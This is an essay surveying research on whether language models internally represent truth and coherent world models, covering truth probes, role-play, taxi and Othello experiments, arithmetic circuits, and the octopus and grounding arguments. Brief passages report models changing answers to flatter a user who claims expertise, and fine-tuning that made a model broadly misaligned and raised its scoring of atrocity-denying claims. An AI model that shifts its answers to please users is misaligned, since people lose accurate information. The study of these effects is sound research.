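It is harder to rule out that probes detect consensus rather than truth, because researchers can only label statements on settled questions. Bao and colleagues concede that their probes probably capture an overlap between accepted belief and objective fact. Arithmetic partly separates the two, because a model can work out sums that few people have written down. In Poulis and colleagues' study, a probe trained on one-step sums scored 0.96 on average on statements about cities, so it must respond to something more general than how often people have repeated a claim.

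But when the training text and the world disagree, probe scores tend to match the text. Probes mostly scored Slocum and colleagues' implanted falsehoods, described earlier, as true. Results for fiction are similar. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tested five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, ethical behaviour and facts within stories, such as "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor". Probes trained on any one kind worked well on the others. A probe that treats Frodo's journey like the boiling point of water could be tracking whether a statement is right about its subject, even if that subject is a novel, or whether the statement agrees with what the model has read, but it is not tracking what happened in the physical world.

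The evidence is mixed on how much context affects truth probes. Bao and colleagues placed correct or incorrect worked examples before examination questions, and the incorrect ones made almost no difference to how well their probes judged the final answer. Poulis and colleagues found a larger effect when they asked a model "Is the following correct?" For simple facts, the truth direction with this question was almost perpendicular to the direction without it, and some probes trained without the question did much worse when it was included.

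*How Context Shapes Truth* (Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma, 2026) measured how far added context rotates the direction between true and false answers. The directions with and without context were nearly perpendicular in early layers and most alike in the middle layers, but they never fully matched. Context that contradicted the model's stored knowledge rotated the direction more than context that agreed with it. But the prompts told the model which answer to give, so some of the rotation may reflect how the model processed that instruction.

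### The effect of playing a role

The clearest failures of truth probes involve endorsement. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on yes-or-no questions put to Gemma 3 27B. To keep the probe from just detecting the answer the model would give, they included examples in which the user declared an "opposite day" and the model answered every question wrongly. They then gave the model a conversation transcript in which it seemed to have praised the powers of chakras and finally described itself as a god.

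After this conversation, the probe still worked on general science questions, but it scored false answers about chakras above true ones. The model's own accuracy fell from 77.8% to 0% on the chakra questions and from 99% to 95% on the general questions. A conversation about whether the model was conscious had a similar effect on the probe, though questions about consciousness have less settled answers.

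Two further experiments suggest that the model's role affected the scores more than the content did. In a scripted argument between two language models, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the scores switched back and forth depending on which side the model was speaking for. A science fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun hardly changed them. Lampinen and colleagues also tried contrast-consistent search, which usually worked in an empty context but did worse than chance on questions about the topic of a long conversation.

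In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) found much smaller effects for historical characters. They trained Llama 3.3 70B to speak as figures such as Darwin, then measured its truth score for claims the character would have believed but that are now known to be false, such as that an invisible aether carries light. On a scale where 0 is the average false statement and 1 is the average true one, training on 300 answers in character raised the scores of these claims by only 0.05. The model played its role convincingly, but when challenged it defended the false claims only 14% of the time.

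Even so, the role had some influence. With every method tested, claims the character would have accepted scored higher, relative to their starting scores, than equally false claims the character would have rejected. The outdated claims rose by 0.05 to 0.43, so they must have started at about 0.38, well above ordinary falsehoods, possibly because they once had wide support and many texts still describe them. More intensive character training raised their scores by 0.12. Training that made the model broadly misaligned raised the scores of false claims that denied or excused historical atrocities by 0.28.

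The two studies are hard to reconcile completely. Lampinen and colleagues read the activations as the model gave an answer, whereas Sturgeon and colleagues mostly presented each claim as coming from the user, though they got similar results when they put the claims in the model's own turn. The two studies also measured different things. Lampinen and colleagues reported reversals, in which a false answer overtakes the true answer to the same question, while Sturgeon and colleagues measured how far false claims had moved on a fixed scale. A long conversation about one topic may also have a stronger effect than a general instruction to be Darwin.

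Ying and colleagues separated truth from what the user wants by telling a model to pretend to be a dishonest person. They labeled false statements as complying with this request and true ones as violating it. With these labels, a probe that tracked only truth should score close to 0, and one that tracked only compliance close to 1. Their probes scored about 0.55, which matches neither.

They also looked at answers that a model had changed to agree with a user who claimed to be an expert. Probes trained on ordinary facts could hardly tell these from answers the model had kept. Such probes did better on the base version of Llama-3.3-70B, which had only been pretrained (0.74), than on the finished chatbot (0.62), so part of this weakness seems to come from later training and not from next-token prediction.

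### Brittle and partial representations

People who think that models represent truth can reply that a brittle representation is still a representation, and that a representation must be able to misrepresent things. A model that marks an implanted claim as true is much like a person who has read thousands of false articles. On this view, truth probes detect what the model has learned to treat as correct. This is a weaker claim than saying they detect truth itself, but it is still incompatible with the lookup reading.

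Failures of transfer can also come from the probe. Ying and colleagues trained a single probe on all their datasets, including the answers that flattered users and the statements from the pretend liar, and it did well on every one. So the activations contain a general truth direction, which probes trained on one dataset often miss. After removing the most general directions, they still found others that worked for only one kind of truth. They conclude that a model has truth directions of many degrees of generality, and that an ordinary probe picks up a mixture of them.

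This account fits the number comparisons, since those probes learned a narrow feature or a general one depending on their training data. But it risks being unfalsifiable, because it can attribute any success to a general direction and any failure to a probe that found a narrow one. Ying and colleagues make it more precise by comparing the directions that probes learn in two domains, giving more weight to the dimensions in which the activations vary most. This similarity predicted almost perfectly how well a probe would transfer, with an *R*² of 0.98. But calculating it requires labelled statements from both domains, so researchers can't use it to decide whether to trust a probe on questions whose answers they don't know.

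Intervention experiments test separately whether the network uses these directions. Marks and Tegmark's interventions changed how models labelled statements, and Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad could make correct completions more likely by shifting the activations before the model reached the key word. When Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad compared four probes, the difference of averages that Marks and Tegmark used had the weakest effect, about a third as large as that of the best direction.

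Ying and colleagues found that shifting activations along directions specific to one kind of truth made a model more confident in correct answers, while shifting them along the general direction made its performance slightly worse. The specific directions are therefore more likely to be internal representations of truth. However, the model might use the general direction for something other than choosing its answers, such as predicting whether the writer of a passage will make another false claim.

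## Does accurate prediction produce one coherent world model or many local rules?

A network can track a state well enough to predict the next token and still lack a consistent model of how the states connect. Probes can easily miss this because they usually read one state at a time. Researchers can detect it by following a network's predictions over many steps or by retraining it on a new task. Some very accurate predictors have done badly on both kinds of test.

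### Why legal moves prove little

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses a variant of Connect 4 to show that predicting legal moves is weak evidence of a world model. Players drop discs into any column that isn't full, on a grid with seven columns and 1,000 rows, until the whole grid is full. A program that always gives each column a probability of 1/7 predicts a legal move in more than 99% of positions, even though it has no information about the board. Two very different boards can allow the same moves for hundreds of turns, until a column fills up on one of them.

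They therefore propose two tests that use longer continuations. The compression test takes two histories that lead to the same state, such as two routes to the same street corner, and checks whether the model allows the same continuations after both. The distinction test takes histories that lead to different states and checks whether the model allows the continuations that are possible from only one of those states. A model counts as allowing a continuation if it gives every token in the continuation a probability above 1%.

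### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Their main experiment used taxi trips in Manhattan, on a street network with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training text gave a starting point, a destination and a list of compass directions. One dataset contained the shortest route for each trip, another the shortest routes after random changes to the street lengths, and a third random walks. The researchers trained transformers on each dataset and tested them on new pairs of start and destination. Between 96% and 99% of the generated routes were valid, and the model trained on shortest routes found the true shortest one 97% of the time.

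| Training routes | Next turn is legal | Probe finds the intersection | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Valid routes with 10% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Shortest, altered lengths | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The models trained on shortest routes failed both new tests, even though the first two columns of scores suggest that all three models had learned the city's layout. Even the random-walk model treated equivalent histories alike only half of the time.

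Some of the low distinction scores can be explained without assuming an incoherent world model. Most legal turns aren't on any shortest route to the destination, so a good predictor of shortest routes should give them almost no probability, and the test then counts those streets as missing. This doesn't explain the compression scores, because a model that rejected the same turns after both histories would pass the compression test. But that test is strict, since a pair of histories scores zero if the model allows even one continuation after one history and not after the other.

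Vafa and colleagues wrote a program to reconstruct the map implied by the random-walk model's routes. It drew streets between the real intersections, adding false ones only when a generated route couldn't otherwise be drawn. The resulting map had streets labelled north-west that ran east, and streets that would have to pass over others. They then drew a map from correct routes with random errors added at the model's own error rate. This map was much closer to the real one, so the model's errors weren't just random deviations from a correct map.

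Detours show how this affects navigation. At each step, the researchers sometimes replaced the model's choice with a random legal turn, always leaving a way to reach the destination. With a 1% chance of a detour at each step, the share of valid routes from the shortest-route model fell from 99% to 69%. The random-walk model still produced 97% valid routes when half of its turns were replaced, and 74% when three quarters were. Its training data included many positions off the shortest route, which the other model's training data never left.

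The same tests showed a similar contrast in Othello. The network trained on random games passed both tests, but the one trained on championship games failed to group most of the openings that lead to the same board, and it failed immediately when the researchers forced unexpected moves. The researchers also gave eight large language models puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the seating, yet its compression score was 0.21, and the other models scored between 0.08 and 0.53. All eight models are now at least two years old, so these scores are weak evidence about current models, but they show that a language model can solve a puzzle without treating equivalent sets of clues alike.

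### What a network learns most easily

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested networks by training them further on small new tasks. Many rules fit any finite set of examples, so a network has to favour some of them when it generalises. This preference is its inductive bias. A network with a world model should favour rules that depend on the state of that world. The researchers call their test an inductive bias probe, but unlike the other probes, it doesn't read activations.

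Their simplest case is a marker that moves along a line of five positions, starting at position 1. The tokens are "left", "right" and "stay", so the histories "right, right, left" and "right, stay, stay" both end at position 2. The researchers give each position a random label, 0 or 1, and train the network on 100 histories, each labelled by its final position. They then record the network's predictions for other histories. They do this for 100 random labellings, starting each time from the same pretrained network. If the network generalises by position, the two example histories should always get the same prediction, while histories that end at different positions should often get different ones.

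Each of these properties has a score, where 1 is perfect and 0 means the predictions carry no information about the state. A transformer scored 0.48 for treating equal positions alike and 0.68 for separating different ones. An LSTM, a type of recurrent network, scored 0.78 and 0.92. Both models predicted legal moves 100% of the time.

On Othello, the transformer scored 0.70 and 0.62, no better than one that started from random parameters (0.71 and 0.84). It separated two different boards less well when they allowed the same next moves (0.46) than when they allowed different ones (0.63). On the line, positions 2, 3 and 4 all allow every move, and networks also confused positions more often when their legal moves were the same. When a network trained to write out the whole Othello board got some squares wrong, its board often still had exactly the same legal moves as the true one.

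This is hard to reconcile with the probes that read nearly every disc correctly from a similar network, and with the edits to its internal board that changed its moves to match. One possible reason is that the task assigned a random label to each whole board. Even a perfect record of the 64 squares doesn't make an arbitrary function of them easy to infer from 100 examples, and a transformer can use the move list instead. Pretraining did help on more natural tasks. A pretrained transformer learned to identify which player had more discs with 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for one that started from random parameters. The inductive bias probe therefore measures which features new training picks up most readily, and a network can have a usable representation of the board that isn't among them.

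### Good orbits and nonsensical forces

The best-known experiment in the 2025 paper concerns planets. Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses, which was enough to predict them. Isaac Newton later explained them by a force,

*F* = *G* *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²,

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. The same law also covers falling objects and tides. Vafa and colleagues asked whether a network that predicts orbits would get as far as Newton.

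Researchers trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted positions in new solar systems with an *R*² above 0.9999. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet, using the true force at 1% of the points in our own solar system. It predicted the force at the remaining points poorly.

In a larger test, the researchers took the network's predicted forces in five samples of solar systems and used a program to search for a formula that fit each sample. The program found a different formula for each one. One was *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), in which the force doesn't depend on distance. The same program found Newton's law in all five samples when they applied it to predictions from a simple model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

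The paper concludes that the transformer behaves as if it had a different law for each sample. The odd formulas are better evidence that it had no law, because this kind of search returns a formula even when no simple one fits.

The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the transformer. The force on a planet depends on its mass, but mass has almost no effect on the planet's path, so it is hard to infer from a list of positions. The simple model received the mass directly. The researchers reduced this problem by giving the transformer two true force values from each solar system in the test, after which only the distance should matter. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and it did no better.

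In a small test, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were given a planet's path and ten force values, and asked for the missing values. The prompt didn't identify the numbers as forces. Most of the answers were poor, although Newton's law had surely appeared many times in the models' training data. The test covered only five solar systems, and newer models have since replaced all three, so it is weak evidence about language models in general.

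### From Kepler to Newton

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure to the design of the orbit model, which divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and gave each interval its own token. Before training, the tokens for neighbouring intervals were no more alike than those for distant ones, so the network had to learn from data which positions were close together. It learned this only roughly. A linear probe recovered the coordinates from the numbers representing the tokens with an *R*² of about 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as a fuzzy cloud. Without precise positions, the network couldn't compute *r*, which it needed to compute 1/*r*².

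To study the effect of the vocabulary, they trained small networks on waves in one dimension. With *V* tokens in the vocabulary and *D* tokens of training data, the quality of the learned map followed

1 − *R*² ≈ 0.52 *D*^−1.15 *V*^1.33.

Doubling the number of intervals therefore requires about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally good.

Feeding the network plain coordinates avoids this problem but lets small errors build up, because each prediction becomes the input for the next. Eventually the predicted planet crashes into the sun or flies away. Liu and colleagues fixed this by adding random noise to the past positions during training, which taught the network to correct for slightly wrong inputs. With the right amount of noise, networks using plain coordinates predicted orbits better than those using tokens.

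Even then, the forces didn't fully appear until the researchers limited how far back the network could look. A short calculation shows why this matters. If positions **r** are recorded at small intervals Δ*t*, then approximately

**r**(next) = 2**r**(now) − **r**(previous) + **a**(now) Δ*t*²,

where **a** is the acceleration. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last bends it towards the sun. A network that sees only two positions needs something like the acceleration to make a good prediction. A network that sees 100 positions can fit an ellipse to them and extend it.

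| Positions the network can see | Probe for the force (*R*²) | Probe for the shape of the ellipse (*R*²) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

The network with the long context predicted distant positions more accurately, because fitting a whole curve is less sensitive to noise. The better predictor had learned Kepler's description of orbits rather than Newton's. An ellipse is still a coherent latent variable, so what the network had learned was far from a set of unrelated rules. It was a world model, but one that doesn't extend to other uses of force.

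The reply shows that the earlier failure wasn't inevitable for transformers, but it doesn't show that the new networks would pass the earlier test. Liu and colleagues used linear probes to look for forces, whereas the 2025 study tested whether a network would use them in a new task. Their problem was also easier, since every planet orbited a sun of the same strength and the acceleration depended only on the planet's position. Choosing a window of two positions also relies on something physicists already know about the answer.

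### Facts that follow from other facts

Detkov and Thomson (2026), in *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?*, study a simpler kind of coherence. They ask whether a network that has learned some facts about a world also gets the facts that follow from them right. Their worlds consist of numbered states and actions that lead from one state to another, and the actions obey a rule that is never stated to the network.

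Suppose that the actions F (forward) and R (right) can be done in either order with the same result, as on an open floor. The training data show three steps:

- F from state 1 leads to state 0.
- R from state 0 leads to state 2.
- R from state 1 leads to state 3.

In the data, F leads from state 1 to state 0, R leads from 0 to 2, and R leads from 1 to 3. Because the order of F and R doesn't matter, F must lead from 3 to 2, a step that never appears in the data. If the rule is instead that L undoes R, then seeing L lead from 2 to 1 implies that R leads from 1 to 2.

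The researchers built worlds with 1,024 states and trained networks on paths made from 95% of the possible steps. They then tested the networks on the other 5%, all of which could be inferred from the 95%. In next-state training, the network sees every state along the path and predicts the next one. Four types of network trained this way learned all the observed steps but did no better than chance on the implied ones, except when the two actions were identical. For one of the rules, the researchers also tried larger transformers (up to about 10 million parameters), larger worlds and longer training, none of which helped.

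This result makes sense given the loss. To predict the result of action R in state 0, the network needs only a stored entry, "R from 0 leads to 2". A table of such entries brings the loss as low as it can go. The entry for F from 3 never comes up in training, so the loss doesn't favour the right answer over a wrong one. In 64% of their errors, the networks gave the result of a different action from the same state.

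In compositional training, the networks learned from the same paths, but with the intermediate states removed from the input. For example, a network had to predict state 2 from "1, F, R" without seeing state 0 in between. Accuracy on the implied steps rose to an average of 96% for three kinds of rule: actions that undo each other, actions that can be done in either order, and pairs of actions that together are equivalent to a third. Accuracy stayed at chance for a fourth kind, in which repeating an action a certain number of times leads back to the start.

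Accuracy also fell when one implied step depended on another. With paths of two actions, a transformer got 95% of steps right when they followed directly from observed ones, 49% when they needed one more inference, and 15% when they needed two more. With paths of four actions, accuracy on steps that needed one more inference rose from 49% to 95%.

Detkov and Thomson then fine-tuned language models (270 million to 4 billion parameters) on facts about 512 renamed people from Wikidata. One version named the person in the middle, as in "Dana's parent is Ines, whose parent is Vera". The other left her name out, as in "Dana's parent's parent is Vera". The models then had to complete sentences such as "Dana's grandparent is". Accuracy was about 1% with the first version and 73% with the second.

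Part of this gain probably comes from wording. A model trained on "Dana's parent's parent is Vera" has already seen the answer and only has to learn that "grandparent" means the same as "parent's parent". In the artificial worlds, removing such paths from training cut accuracy from 92% to 50%, which is still far above chance. The models did not learn to infer "Ines's child is Dana" from "Dana's parent is Ines" in either version. A parent may have several children, and in a small artificial family tree even a 10% chance of a second child lowered accuracy from 99% to 63%.

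Ordinary next-token prediction differs from next-state training, despite the similar names. Next-state training gives the full state after every action, so the network has nothing hidden to track. An Othello transcript or a list of taxi directions gives only the actions, as compositional training does, but never requires the model to output the state. Ordinary prose falls in between, because writers state some facts and leave others to be inferred. The taxi models also show that leaving out the states isn't enough by itself to produce a coherent world model.

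### Training a network to predict further ahead

Researchers can also change the loss directly. Teoh and colleagues developed next-latent prediction, which trains a network to predict its own next activations as well as the next token. On the random-walk taxi data, they compared it with ordinary training and with multi-token prediction, in which a network predicts several upcoming tokens at once.

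| Training | Compression | Valid routes with 75% detours | Effective dimensions of the final activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next token only | 0.65 | 85% | 160 |
| Multi-token | 0.64 | 95% | 58 |
| Next-latent | 0.71 | 95% | 53 |

The model in the first row already does better than the original random-walk model, which scored 0.50 on compression and 74% with the same number of detours. Teoh and colleagues went through the data six times instead of once because the model was still improving after the first pass, so stopping early probably caused some of the incoherence in the original study. But even the best network still failed to treat equivalent histories alike in 29% of cases.

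Next-latent training helped more on a puzzle that requires combining given numbers to reach a target. A network trained to predict its own activations one step ahead solved 54.8% of the puzzles, compared with 33.1% for ordinary training. In language models with 1.3 billion parameters, though, the best version of the method raised average accuracy on standard tests only from 58.8% to 59.2%. Those tests may not depend much on a compact world model, or the benefit may be smaller on ordinary text.

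Multi-token prediction can also create false connections. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) shows this with two paths, A → C → E and B → D → E. A small model trained to predict one step ahead learned only the steps it had seen. When it was also trained to predict two steps ahead, it began to connect A to D, a step that never occurred in training. C and D both lead to E, so learning to predict E two steps after A strengthened the link from A to D as well as the link from A to C.

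Their remedy keeps the model's forecasts of its later activations close to the actual ones, much as next-latent prediction does. On street networks, they measured how similar the model's activations were after different routes with the same goal and the same next position. The similarity was 0.22 with ordinary training, 0.32 when the model predicted four tokens, and 0.38 with the remedy. The remedy also reduced illegal shortcuts. Making activations similar for histories with the same future is useful only if the model still gets the intermediate steps right.

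Changing the architecture can have a similar effect. Núñez-Molina, Gómez and Geffner (2025), in *From Next Token Prediction to (STRIPS) World Models*, trained transformers on sequences of actions in five planning problems, without showing them the states. They could extract a clear world model from the trained networks, in the form of explicit rules giving the conditions and effects of each action. A standard planning program could use these rules to reach new goals.

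A transformer with ordinary attention failed on sequences longer than those in its training data. A transformer whose attention favoured the most recent relevant action succeeded, because whether a door is open depends only on the last action that opened or closed it. The training data also included sequences labelled as impossible, and such labels are rare in ordinary text.

### Narrow rules in arithmetic

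Researchers can use arithmetic to look for coherence inside full-sized language models because the right general procedure is known. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch et al., 2024) examined four models, including Llama 3 8B and 70B. It found that about 200 neurons in each of the later layers were enough to produce most of the smaller Llama model's performance on simple sums, and that 91% of these neurons followed a recognisable narrow rule.

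When a language model completes "226 − 68 =", one neuron is active because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it makes every number in that range slightly more likely. Suppose a second neuron does the same for numbers that end in 8, and a third for numbers between 100 and 160 (these two are invented). Many numbers fit each pattern, but only 158 fits all three. The model reaches the answer by adding up many such small effects.

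The researchers tested this by switching off all the neurons that implemented one type of rule. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, on sums where that rule applied, and fell less on other sums. When the model made a mistake, it usually had plenty of relevant neurons, but their combined support for the right answer was too weak. In Pythia-6.9B, the same kind of mechanism was present at the earliest stage of training they examined and developed gradually after that. The researchers call this mechanism a "bag of heuristics", halfway between memorising sums and using a general method.

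*The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) found that language models adding numbers from left to right follow a narrow rule, looking only one digit ahead to decide whether to carry. In 347 + 256, the tens add up to 9, so they produce a carry only if the units do. The units add up to 13, which makes the correct hundreds digit 6 instead of 5. A model that looks only as far as the tens can't determine which is right. Sums of several numbers cause more of these problems.

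Other studies find more orderly mechanisms. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports separate groups of neurons for different digit positions, and *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) finds that models place numbers along a helix and add them by rotation. In the simplest version, the last digit is an angle on a dial with ten positions. Adding 6 (216 degrees) and 8 (288 degrees) gives 504 degrees, which is one full turn plus 144 degrees. That is the position of 4, the last digit of 14.

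Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama-3.1-8B uses such a method for much more than written sums. When asked which month is six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and later layers convert 14 into February. It doesn't move around the circle of months described earlier. The same 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in their part of the layer, do the addition for numbers, months, weekdays and hours. Different groups of these neurons track the sum modulo different numbers, such as 2, 5 and 10.

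The evidence comes from interventions on the model's activations. Copying the relevant activations from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months tended to make the model answer "February". Copying them from "six months after August" into an unrelated sum tended to make it answer 14, or sometimes 114. This second edit produced one of the two predicted numbers in over 60% of cases, and the model never answered with a month. The edits wouldn't have had these effects if the model had relied on a rule tied to the word "August".

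The two accounts are closer than their titles suggest. A neuron that responds to sums ending in 4 looks like a narrow rule on its own, but a full set of such neurons for every dial amounts to a general method of addition. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) similarly argues that what is called a "circuit" is often several interacting mechanisms. It adds that finding a general circuit justifies trusting the model on new cases only as long as the model keeps using that circuit. As with Othello-GPT's board, narrow rules must cover all the cases and feed a common record to form a general method. The addition neurons largely do both, but a one-digit lookahead misses important cases.

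### What decides the outcome

The objective matters because training does little to make a network learn a connection that never affects its loss. This fully explains the failure of next-state training but only partly explains the taxi models, because treating two routes to the same corner differently raises the loss slightly whenever it leads to a worse prediction.

Training data seem to matter at least as much as the training objective. With the same objective, training on random taxi routes and random Othello games produced far more coherent world models than training on efficient routes and expert games. Random data reach the same state in many more ways, so expert records alone may be a poor source for learning a world model. Ordinary text has some of this variety because millions of people describe the same places and events from different starting points, but it has much less for obscure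 facts.

Architecture affects which of several good solutions a network finds. The transformers did worse than recurrent networks on the five-position line, and limiting how much of the past a network could see led it to represent forces instead of ellipses. But architecture isn't decisive, because compositional training worked in all four types of network that Detkov and Thomson tried.

A small network that predicts taxi directions very well but has learned an impossible street map is enough to show that accurate prediction doesn't always produce a coherent world model. Such networks are much weaker evidence that large language models lack one. The taxi model was trained only on directions, while a large language model is also trained on maps and explanations of how maps work. It can write out intermediate steps, and later training rewards it for correct results. The experiments with small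 networks don't test these advantages. A method that helps a small network a great deal may also hardly help a large one, as happened with next-latent prediction.

The direct evidence from language models is mixed, even within one model. When Llama-3.1-8B gave the wrong answer to "twenty months after October", copying its activations into an addition problem often showed that it had correctly computed 30. It had a general method for adding but an unreliable one for converting the result to a month.

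## Can the pattern-matching view be restated so that it fits the evidence?

The lookup reading can't account for the representation of the board inside Othello-GPT. Separate narrow rules don't explain why editing one disc in that representation changes a whole set of predicted moves. Someone who accepts both results can still say that language models match patterns, because inferring a hidden variable from data is a form of statistics.

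### When everything counts as statistics

This reply is true, but it would have been just as true if probes had found nothing beyond word counts.

The broad statistical reading does set one limit, which is that a model can't learn from text a distinction that makes no difference to the text, such as the exact ammonia level when doctors only ever write "elevated". People who think models track what text is about accept the same limit, so testing it can't distinguish the two views.

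The broad reading also seems to cover people. In his Astral Codex Ten essay, Alexander appeals to predictive coding, the neuroscience theory that the brain constantly predicts its next sensory input and adjusts its connections to predict better. On this theory, a child learns to add partly because only addition correctly predicts what a teacher will say after "three plus three is". Alexander calls this a very close but inexact analogue of next-token prediction. If he is roughly right, and pattern matching means whatever a system learns by predicting, then much of human knowledge is pattern matching and the phrase no longer identifies a shortcoming of machines.

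It is better to distinguish models from people by what they learn from. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that children don't learn a language just by hearing it. They cite Dutch-speaking children who chose to watch German television and learned no German, and infants who picked up Mandarin sound distinctions from a person in the room but not from television or radio. On their account, a child needs to attend to the same thing as another person while that person talks about it. A text-only model never does this, however well it learns the statistics of text.

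### The octopus on the telegraph line

Bender and Koller define meaning as the relation between expressions and the purposes for which people use them, which they call communicative intents. They argue that nobody could learn this relation from expressions alone, because communicative intents concern something outside language.

They imagine two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and exchanging messages through an underwater cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus, which can't see either island, taps the cable. It knows no English but is very good at detecting statistical patterns, and it learns to predict B's replies. Then it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

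The octopus handles small talk well, since its replies only have to be coherent. Next, A describes a coconut catapult she has invented and asks for suggestions. The octopus doesn't know what "coconut" or "rope" refers to, so it sends "Cool idea, great job!", which B used to say in reply to similar messages. Finally, a bear chases A, who asks how to make a weapon from some sticks. Bender and Koller say that the octopus would fail here, because the task requires connecting words to things.

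The story supports a claim about meaning and a prediction that a system trained only on linguistic form would fail a sufficiently sensitive test. In 2019, Bender and Koller gave the bear emergency to GPT-2, which answered, "You're not going to get away with this!" Current chatbots give sensible advice in such cases, but their developers have trained them on more than form, so this doesn't settle whether the prediction is true.

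The claim about meaning is much harder to test. Bender and Koller discuss translation systems trained on separate texts in two languages, with no example translations. They concede that such systems would seem to contradict their conclusion if they became as accurate as ordinary ones. But they add that this might instead show that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. If that answer is always available, no level of performance can count against the claim.

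They also grant that a network's internal representations capture similarity of meaning, which they call a weak reflection of the real thing. A defender of the pattern-matching view can therefore accept every successful probe and still say that the model represents the structure of text, not the world. According to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, researchers in the field surveyed in 2022 were split about evenly on whether a model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial sense.

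### What a proof about meaning assumes

*Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues, 2021) formalizes part of this argument. Programmers often write assertions, lines stating that two expressions have the same value, which give a reader indirect evidence of what the code does. Merrill and colleagues asked how much a learner could get from such evidence. They let the learner ask whether any two expressions are equal in any context, which is more than text provides, since text contains only the assertions that someone wrote. The learner has to use a finite number of answers to give each expression a representation. A second program, which can't ask questions, must then tell from two representations whether the expressions are equal in a given context.

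They proved that this is possible if every expression has the same value wherever it is valid, as in sums of whole numbers. The learner lists all strings in a fixed order, shortest first. To represent "2+6", it goes down the list, asking whether each string equals "2+6", and stops at the first one that does, which is "8". It then uses the position of "8" in the list as the representation of "2+6". The expressions "5+3" and "8" get the same number, and unequal expressions get different ones.

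The method can fail if values depend on context. Merrill and colleagues constructed a family of languages, each with its own fixed number *M*, which the learner isn't given. Every program contains a whole number *n* and a function that returns "true" if *n* is less than *M* and "false" otherwise. The learner has to represent this function so that the second program can compute, for any *n*, whether the function returns "true".

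Suppose *M* is infinite, so the function always returns "true". The learner asks about various values of *n*, the largest of which is 1,000, and every answer is yes. It would have received the same answers if *M* were 1,001, so it must produce the same representations in both cases. But when *n* is 1,001, the function returns "true" only in the first case, so the representations are wrong for one of them. Asking more questions doesn't help, because some finite *M* always lies just beyond the largest *n* tested.

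This result depends on the demanding requirement that the learner be right in every context, and on *M* having no upper limit. If *n* never exceeded a million, the learner could find where the answers change by repeatedly halving the range, which would take about 20 questions. A person who could run the programs could not settle every case in advance from a finite number of runs either. The result therefore reflects the limits of finite evidence more than any special weakness of text. Merrill and colleagues say they have proved nothing about natural languages, though they think a similar result is likely to hold there.

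Merrill and colleagues' positive result is also limited, because the learner finds out that "2+6" and "8" have the same value but not what that value is. They accept that if meaning consists of picking out objects in the world, a system with only text lacks it in a direct sense. They asked whether such a system could at least reproduce the relations between meanings.

### Can structure fix what words refer to?

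*Do Language Models Have Semantics?* (Søgaard, 2025) separates inferential semantics, which concerns how pieces of text relate to each other, from referential semantics, which concerns how they relate to the world. Søgaard suspects that even people who call models "syntax all the way down" mostly mean only that models lack referential semantics.

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, think that most of meaning comes from relations between concepts. They point out that a postage stamp could be made of glass or consist only of a barcode, because what makes it a stamp is roughly that someone pays for it and attaches it to a letter to have the letter delivered. When credit cards became a form of payment, everyone knew at once that they could use one to buy stamps. Words like "justice" have meaning without referring to an object. They treat reference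 as one optional part of a concept's role, and they grant that the octopus lacks other parts, such as what a coconut looks like.

This is more convincing for stamps than for coconuts. Søgaard argues that structure can also help with coconuts, if the relations among words are similar enough to the relations among things. Researchers have built bilingual dictionaries by aligning word representations learned separately from two languages, without using any known translations. Others have aligned language models with image models and with recordings of brain activity, sometimes using a few known pairs. If alignment with images needed no known pairs, it would come close to meeting another of Bender and Koller's challenges, in which a system receives English text and photographs that are not matched to the text, and then has to answer questions about a picture.

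An old objection applies here. Bertrand Russell held that people know only the structure of the external world, and in 1928 the mathematician Max Newman replied that this would be almost no knowledge at all. *Structuralism, Empiricism, and Newman's Objection* (Bueno and Meier, 2019) explains that any collection with enough things in it can be organised to have any given structure. For example, the circle of months in a language model matches the calendar. If we are free to choose which object comes "next" after which, the circle also matches any twelve objects, and the match shows only that there are twelve of them.

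Søgaard answers that we can't choose the relations in this way, because the measure of distance inside the model is fixed and the relations outside it have to be recognisable ones, such as distance in time or space. Bueno and Meier defend a similar remedy for scientific theories, which is to specify what the structure is about. They admit that the resulting view is no longer purely structural.

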